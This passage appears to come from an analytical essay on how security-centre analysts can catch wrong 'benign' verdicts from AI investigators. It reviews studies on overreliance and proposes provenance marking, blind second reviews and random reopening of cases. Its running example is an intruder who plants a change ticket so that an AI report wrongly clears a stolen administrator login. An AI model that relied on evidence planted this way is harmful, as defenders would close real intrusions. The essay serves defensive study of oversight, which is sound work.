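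Analysts did best when a single fact was enough to decide the case. All 12 recognised a scheduled security scan, and eight explained it, mostly by looking up the scanning machine in the centre's inventory. In harder cases, many complained that they lacked information that was available in the logs or the inventory. Confidence and experience did not reliably predict who explained well. One analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning. The three best performers compared several log fields and checked them against the inventory.

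The marking was strict enough that "Everything is normal" did not count as a reason for calling an alarm false. Moosmann and colleagues accept that some analysts may have understood a case but described it badly, and they don't claim that the results apply to other centres.

Nobody in the study reviewed anyone else's reasoning, so any conclusion about review is an inference. Recognising a bad reason is often easier than writing a good one, and an analyst who couldn't have explained the firewall rule might still notice that a report had misread it. But an analyst who senses that a login is routine and can't say why has little to compare with the report's reasons. She may accept them because they lead to the verdict she already had. Her hunch then has a written justification, and anyone who reads the file later will see two judgments that agree.

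Intuition could also protect an analyst from a convincing but wrong report. If she reached her verdict without an explicit argument, a well-written one might not change her mind, and she could still feel that something was off about the login after reading a tidy matrix. But she might not act on that feeling, because she would have to defend it against a page of cited evidence.

### The structure that practitioners ask for

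Practitioners treat written-out reasoning as a sign of good work. For *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) interviewed 15 people who write, review or approve reports on security alerts at eight organisations. Most of these organisations had no formal criteria for a good report, but the veterans judged reports by similar standards, which the researchers condensed into 11 criteria.

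Two of the criteria nearly describe a hypothesis matrix. A good report sets out its hypotheses, the evidence examined and the interim judgments. It also links the evidence to the conclusion clearly enough that, in one interviewee's words, "a third party could reproduce the same reasoning". Participants complained that reports often don't show how the author considered alternative explanations, particularly a false alarm.

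It is sensible to require a report to set out the alternatives it rejected. When a person writes the report, this takes effort and usually means that they thought about those alternatives. A language model can fill in the same section with almost no effort, whether or not it looked for evidence that could have supported them. Reviewers who learned to treat structure as a sign of diligence may keep doing so when a model wrote the report. No study has tested this, but if they do, their experience would make them easier to mislead in this respect.

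The report on the administrator's login would do well on both criteria. It names an intruder as an alternative explanation, lists the evidence, and explains why planned maintenance fits better. A third party could reproduce the reasoning from the same ticket and would reach the same wrong verdict.

Some of the other criteria would help. One covers the assumptions and constraints behind the analysis, which could reveal the belief that only staff file tickets. The checklist that Okada and colleagues built from the interviews and published guidelines also covers whether each piece of evidence comes with its source and how the analyst obtained it. However, its evidence category is optional, depending on the incident. A source can also be too general to help, as when "ticketing system" is correct but doesn't show who wrote the ticket.

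Experts may also apply such criteria differently. A practitioner and one of the researchers, both with more than seven years' experience, independently scored ten real reports. They agreed on whether a report satisfied an item for only a little over 60% of the items.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given analysts the same incorrect verdict of "benign" with and without structured reasoning. Bono gave analysts wrong verdicts without varying the reasoning. Rajhans varied the explanations but didn't report on wrong verdicts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners as future work, but its subject is trust signals more broadly.

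A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning working analysts to different versions of the same report. One group would see only the verdict. Three others would also see the records behind it, one in a plain list, one in a step-by-step rationale, and one in a hypothesis matrix. The plain list is needed because citations can raise trust by themselves. If analysts accepted more wrong verdicts with the matrix than with the list, the difference would come from the reasoning and its layout. A fifth group could see evidence for and against each type of event with no recommendation, as in the user study in *ContextBuddy* (2025). This group would show how much the verdict itself contributes.

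In a study of this question, most of the AI's verdicts should be right, as they are in practice. Some of the wrong ones should come from ordinary mistakes and others from planted evidence. For every planted ticket, the analysts would need access to a record that the intruder couldn't alter and the report didn't cite, such as a log of which account filed the ticket. Matching cases with genuine tickets would need the same kind of log, so that analysts couldn't identify the planted tickets just by seeing that a log was available. The researchers could then record who opened the log, which would measure checking much more directly than a questionnaire does.

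Premises 4 and 5 would be strongly supported if analysts with a matrix opened that log less often and accepted more of the wrong verdicts. If they accepted more right and wrong verdicts alike, the matrix would have made them more trusting but no more discerning. If they opened the log more often, perhaps because the intruder column reminded them to consider an intruder, that would seriously weaken the argument.

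Such a trial would have to be large. With about 55 analysts in each group and one wrong verdict each, as in the Microsoft trial, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more between two formats. Detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 400 judgments of wrong verdicts per group. Showing each analyst several wrong verdicts would reduce the number of analysts needed, but would also make them more suspicious than they are at work.

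Larger trials are also harder to make realistic. The expertise objection relies partly on analysts knowing their own organisation, including who is on holiday and who can file a ticket. Moosmann and colleagues let analysts use that knowledge by testing them on one centre's own alarms, but had only 12 participants. A trial with hundreds of analysts would have to invent an organisation and teach them about it, so it would probably understate what experienced staff can catch.

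## Review methods that could catch a wrong verdict

A security centre can't wait for such a trial before it reviews verdicts, but it can still judge a review aid in advance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a path from entrance to exit and draws it. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can follow the drawn one and check whether it crosses a wall. Without the drawing, a person has to solve the maze or trust the AI.

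This argument assumes that the answer can be checked, that checking it takes less effort than working it out, and that the person knows enough to recognise a correct solution. For a single decision, it matters little whether the explanation is faithful to the AI's own process, because a path that reaches the exit of a maze is good however the AI found it.

Fok and Weld support the thesis with published experiments on 29 tasks. On five of them, the explanation allowed verification, and people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. On 21 others, it didn't, and the team had no such advantage. The team also had an advantage on the remaining three, but the AI's recommendation and confidence score were enough to produce it without the explanation. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known.

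### What a reviewer can verify in a matrix

The thesis partly supports using a matrix. In a harder version of the maze, the AI must say which of three exits is closest. Fok and Weld expect that showing a path to the recommended exit would help very little, but that showing the shortest paths to all three would let a person compare them. A matrix similarly shows how the evidence fits each explanation.

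The cells are hard to check. Fok and Weld say that highlighted text rarely lets people verify an answer, except for factual questions answered from a trusted source. For example, a sentence from an encyclopedia is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm. The change ticket for the administrator's login looks like this kind of evidence, but its text can't show who wrote it. If an intruder can file tickets, the ticket is not a trusted source and the exception doesn't apply.

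Verification can also work in only one direction. One reliable record, such as proof that the administrator was on a flight without internet access, could almost rule out planned maintenance, but a careful intruder could produce any number of records consistent with it. The most useful check is therefore to look for a record that could contradict the benign verdict and that the intruder couldn't have written.

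### Links, screenshots and contradictions

Links to sources make checking easier. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no style questions each, with answers from a fictional AI that was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

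| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links alone lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with correct ones. With an explanation beside them, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as with no help at all. Most security reports contain an explanation, so the last row is the relevant one. (People agreed with so many wrong answers because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

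Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate, people who opened one in these cases still usually gave the wrong answer.

People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves (70%) than when they were consistent (83%). One explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that work out to about half. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the difference may partly be due to those three questions rather than the contradictions.

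*It is Not Yet Another Tool* provides the closest evidence from security work. It describes a university centre where analysts were reluctant to accept search results that the AI assistant reported as text, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. The researchers then used software to take a screenshot of each page the assistant consulted. Analysts kept at least some of these screenshots in 95 of the next 105 reports. The researchers saw the analysts become much more willing to use the assistant, although only three tickets predate the change.

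The screenshots guard against invented search results, because a model that writes only text can't produce an image of the page. However, a screenshot of a planted ticket is still authentic, so it can't show the reviewer that the ticket was planted. Links have the same weakness. If the intruder also makes the ticket match the tool, the reviewer has no contradiction to notice.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

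A reviewer who reaches her own view first has something to compare with the report. The best-known test of this idea, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), predates ChatGPT. It analysed 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times in four. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used a "cognitive forcing" design, which made them answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

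When the AI was wrong, people using a forcing design followed its choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the others. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the others. But people without any AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs undid only part of the harm. The study combined the results for the three designs and found no significant differences among them, so it doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay.

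*First Impressions* (2026) gives more specific support for reading the evidence first. AI summaries of customer reviews swayed people most when shown before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion.

Even so, deciding first is weak protection against wrong advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had about 400 people answer two difficult questions from the US law school admissions test, see advice from GPT-4o, and answer again. Some saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or as an argument without a stated answer. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

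| Form of advice | Switched to correct advice | Switched to wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

With plain advice, people gave up their own answer for a wrong one more than half the time. All three changes reduced this, but highlighting and leaving the answer unstated also made people reject more good advice. Bo and colleagues conclude that such interventions reduce overreliance but don't generally make people better at choosing when to rely on the model.

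The reminder was the exception. It improved people's choices on these questions, but the improvement only just reached statistical significance and didn't recur when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a permanent warning, so the result only weakly supports adding one to every security report.

The closest evidence from security work is Microsoft's phishing trial. Analysts working without the agent missed far fewer of the threats it had wrongly cleared than analysts who used it. This suggests that a judgment formed without seeing the verdict is useful, although nobody tested having analysts decide first and then read the verdict.

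If evidence was planted, the benefit depends on what the reviewer reads before she decides. If she looks up the login and finds the planted ticket, she may well conclude that the login was benign. The AI's report then appears to confirm her opinion, even though both are based on the same false ticket.

### A case for each side

Two-sided explanations are meant to keep people considering the rejected hypothesis. In the exam experiment, they seemed to help people about as much as full reasoning traces did, but the sample was too small to be sure that either one helped.

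*ContextBuddy* tested software that shows people evidence for and against each type of event that could explain a network alert, without recommending one. Its 13 participants classified 65% of alerts correctly when they had every available feature, and 87% when the software selected the relevant ones. Selecting features also reduced the time per alert from 187 seconds to 142. The comparison tests only the selection of evidence, so it doesn't show whether presenting both sides helped. Only one participant had used an intrusion detection system before, and each person saw only four alerts per condition.

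A case against the benign verdict can also rely on the same planted records as the case for it. For the administrator's login, a model might argue that the machine is unfamiliar and that intruders sometimes use approved tools, but the ticket would still explain both points. The opposing case would be more useful if its author had to assume that the intruder wrote every record they could have written, and then name a record that would be different if the work were genuine. No published experiment appears to have tested that instruction.

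### Marking who could have written each record

With provenance marking, each row of the matrix shows who could have created or altered the record, and whether that includes the suspected intruder. If it does, the investigator weighs the record again under a hypothesis in which the intruder has that access.

In the running example, the suspected intruder has the administrator's password. The ticketing system accepts tickets from any staff account, so anyone who stole that password can file one. The investigator no longer has to guess what share of intruders can file tickets.

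| Evidence | Who could have produced it | Effect on the odds of intrusion before marking | Effect after marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login from an unfamiliar machine | Anyone with the password | × 3 | × 3 |
| Matching change ticket | Anyone with a staff account | × 1/20 | × 1 |
| Approved maintenance tool | Anyone logged in as the administrator | × 1/2 | × 1 |
| Recommended action | | Close the case | Verify the ticket by an independent route |

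The unfamiliar machine still counts as evidence of an intrusion, because an intruder has little reason to fake such evidence. The ticket and the tool no longer count as evidence against one. With the invented figures used earlier, this raises the probability of an intrusion from under 1% to 25%, which is too low to call the login malicious but too high to close the case.

An independent check relies on nothing the suspected account can change. A log of who filed the ticket qualifies only if administrators can't edit it, and a phone call to the administrator qualifies if the analyst takes the number from a protected staff list rather than from the ticket. Suppose a genuine administrator confirms planned work in 95% of calls, and one whose account has been stolen mistakenly confirms it in 1%. A confirmation would lower the probability of an intrusion from 25% to about 0.35%, and any other result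 would raise it to about 87%. One call is therefore stronger evidence than several more records that the intruder could have written.

This method does not appear to have been tested directly in security work. The graffiti experiment suggests that a label alone would not be enough, since people still gave weight to claims from informants they had rated as no better than chance, so the procedure has to change how much the evidence counts. The labels should come from the organisation's access settings, because a model that infers them from the ticket's text could mislabel evidence if the author field contains a false name.

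Working analysts might also override the new recommendation. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, analysts deleted the assistant's expressions of uncertainty from 26 of 108 reports and closed 26 of the 40 alerts it had called uncertain as benign. Many of these decisions were probably right, since 15 of the 26 closures involved the same kind of network connection, which is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. But an analyst who is used to removing needless caution could also remove "verify the ticket". The check would be harder to skip if the system kept the case open until someone recorded the result.

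Provenance marking can fail in other ways. If the intruder has more access than the organisation knows, a planted record will carry a reassuring label. If almost every record is open to almost everyone, analysts will see the same warning on every case and learn to ignore it.

### A second examiner who doesn't know the first answer

Reviewers in forensic science have a long history of confirming colleagues' mistakes. In 2004, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Other FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match, knowing that the FBI had already identified him. Spanish police then matched the print to another man, and the FBI withdrew its identification.

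In a small 2006 experiment, Dror, Charlton and Péron gave five fingerprint experts pairs of prints that the experts had themselves declared a match years earlier, but told them the prints were the ones from the Mayfield error. Four of the five changed their conclusion. Knowing someone else's answer, or believing it was wrong, can evidently affect even an expert's reading of the same marks.

In a blind second examination, the new examiner doesn't see the earlier conclusion. Ulery and colleagues (2011) had 169 fingerprint examiners each compare about 100 pairs of prints. The examiners declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people, and wrongly excluded 7.5% of the true matches. The researchers compared different examiners' answers to the same pairs and found that a blind second opinion would have caught all the false matches and most of the wrong exclusions.

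For a security alert, the second analyst would receive the alert and access to the records, but not the verdict, rationale or matrix. In Microsoft's trial, analysts working without the agent missed 17% of the threats that the agent had wrongly cleared. If two such analysts made their mistakes independently, both would miss the same threat only about 3% of the time. Planted evidence undermines this calculation because both analysts may find the same false ticket and believe it. Their agreement would then look like strong confirmation.

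The second examination therefore needs different evidence as well as a different person. Some forensic scientists recommend that examiners record what they see in a crime-scene mark before they look at the suspect's print, so that the print doesn't shape what they see. A security centre could adapt this by having the second analyst write a judgment based only on records the intruder could not have tampered with. She would then open the ticket and check whether it adequately explained any login she had found suspicious. This proposal is an inference from work on fingerprints. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* suggests hiring independent analysts to redo some tickets, but only as a future way to measure the assistant's accuracy.

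### Reopening closed cases at random

Unlike the other methods, random re-investigation happens after a case closes. Reviewers take a random sample of closed cases and investigate each one again in full, using independent records where possible. Because the selection is random, an intruder can't avoid it by making a case look tidy.

Reopening a sample of closed alerts catches few intrusions directly. Suppose a centre closes 1,000 alerts a week as benign, of which 4.5 are false closures, as in the earlier example with reasoned reports. If it reopens 20 of the 1,000 each week and re-investigation exposes 70% of errors, it will find about three false closures a year and miss more than 200.

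The main benefit is an estimate of the error rate, which a centre otherwise lacks. Finding three errors in the 1,040 cases reopened over a year would suggest that about four in every 1,000 closures are false. Finding none would make a rate above about four in 1,000 unlikely. Both estimates hold only if the re-investigation exposes 70% of errors. If the investigators only reread the planted tickets, finding no errors would be falsely reassuring.

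Three errors a year are too few to teach individual reviewers when to doubt a report. A centre could add invented cases whose verdicts are known to be wrong to the queue, which would give reviewers feedback and show how many such verdicts they catch. The invented cases would have to include planted evidence, or the centre would measure only how well reviewers catch ordinary mistakes.

Provenance marks could make the search more efficient. Suppose four of 1,000 benign verdicts rest on planted evidence, and all four are among 100 cases marked as depending on records open to the intruder. Investigators would find planted evidence once in every 36 cases they reopened from that group, compared with once in every 357 across the whole queue. The centre should still reopen some of the other 900 cases, because the marks may be wrong.

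### What the methods cost

Extra review competes with new alerts for analysts' time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that best reduce overreliance also tend to be the most frustrating, so a method can fail because staff work around it.

The table estimates the extra time for 1,000 benign verdicts. The minute for opening a record comes from Kim and colleagues, whose participants took about a minute longer on questions where they opened a link. The 45 minutes for a full investigation is the manual triage time that one analyst reported on Reddit. The other figures are assumptions, and a real centre would need to replace them with its own.

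| Method | Extra work | Hours | Evidence from security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a cited record | 1 minute per case | 17 | Analysts adopted screenshots, but nobody measured errors caught |
| Deciding first | 10 minutes per case | 167 | Indirect, from Microsoft's phishing trial |
| Reading a case for each side | 2 minutes per case | 33 | A small study that didn't isolate the format |
| Provenance marking | 1 minute per case, and a 5-minute call for 100 cases | 25 | No published test apparent |
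| Blind second examination | 45 minutes for 50 cases | 38 | No published test apparent |
| Random re-investigation | 45 minutes for 20 cases | 15 | No published test apparent |

The methods cover different numbers of cases, so the hours don't show how much each method achieves for the time spent. A blind second examination of all 1,000 cases would take 750 hours, which would defeat the purpose of using an AI investigator. Provenance marking also takes setup time that the table doesn't include, since someone has to work out who can write to each system and keep that information current.

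The lack of testing is a wider problem in the field. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a literature survey, lists interfaces that "strengthen analyst judgment rather than bypass it" and protection against adversaries among the things security centres still need.

The case for checking the administrator's login, however, doesn't depend on a trial. At a 25% chance of intrusion, a five-minute call is worthwhile if missing the intrusion would be worse than losing about 20 minutes of an analyst's time. Even at the original 0.8%, the call is worthwhile if a miss would be worse than losing about ten hours, as it easily could be with a stolen administrator's account. Either estimate justifies the call, but someone first has to realise that the ticket needs checking.
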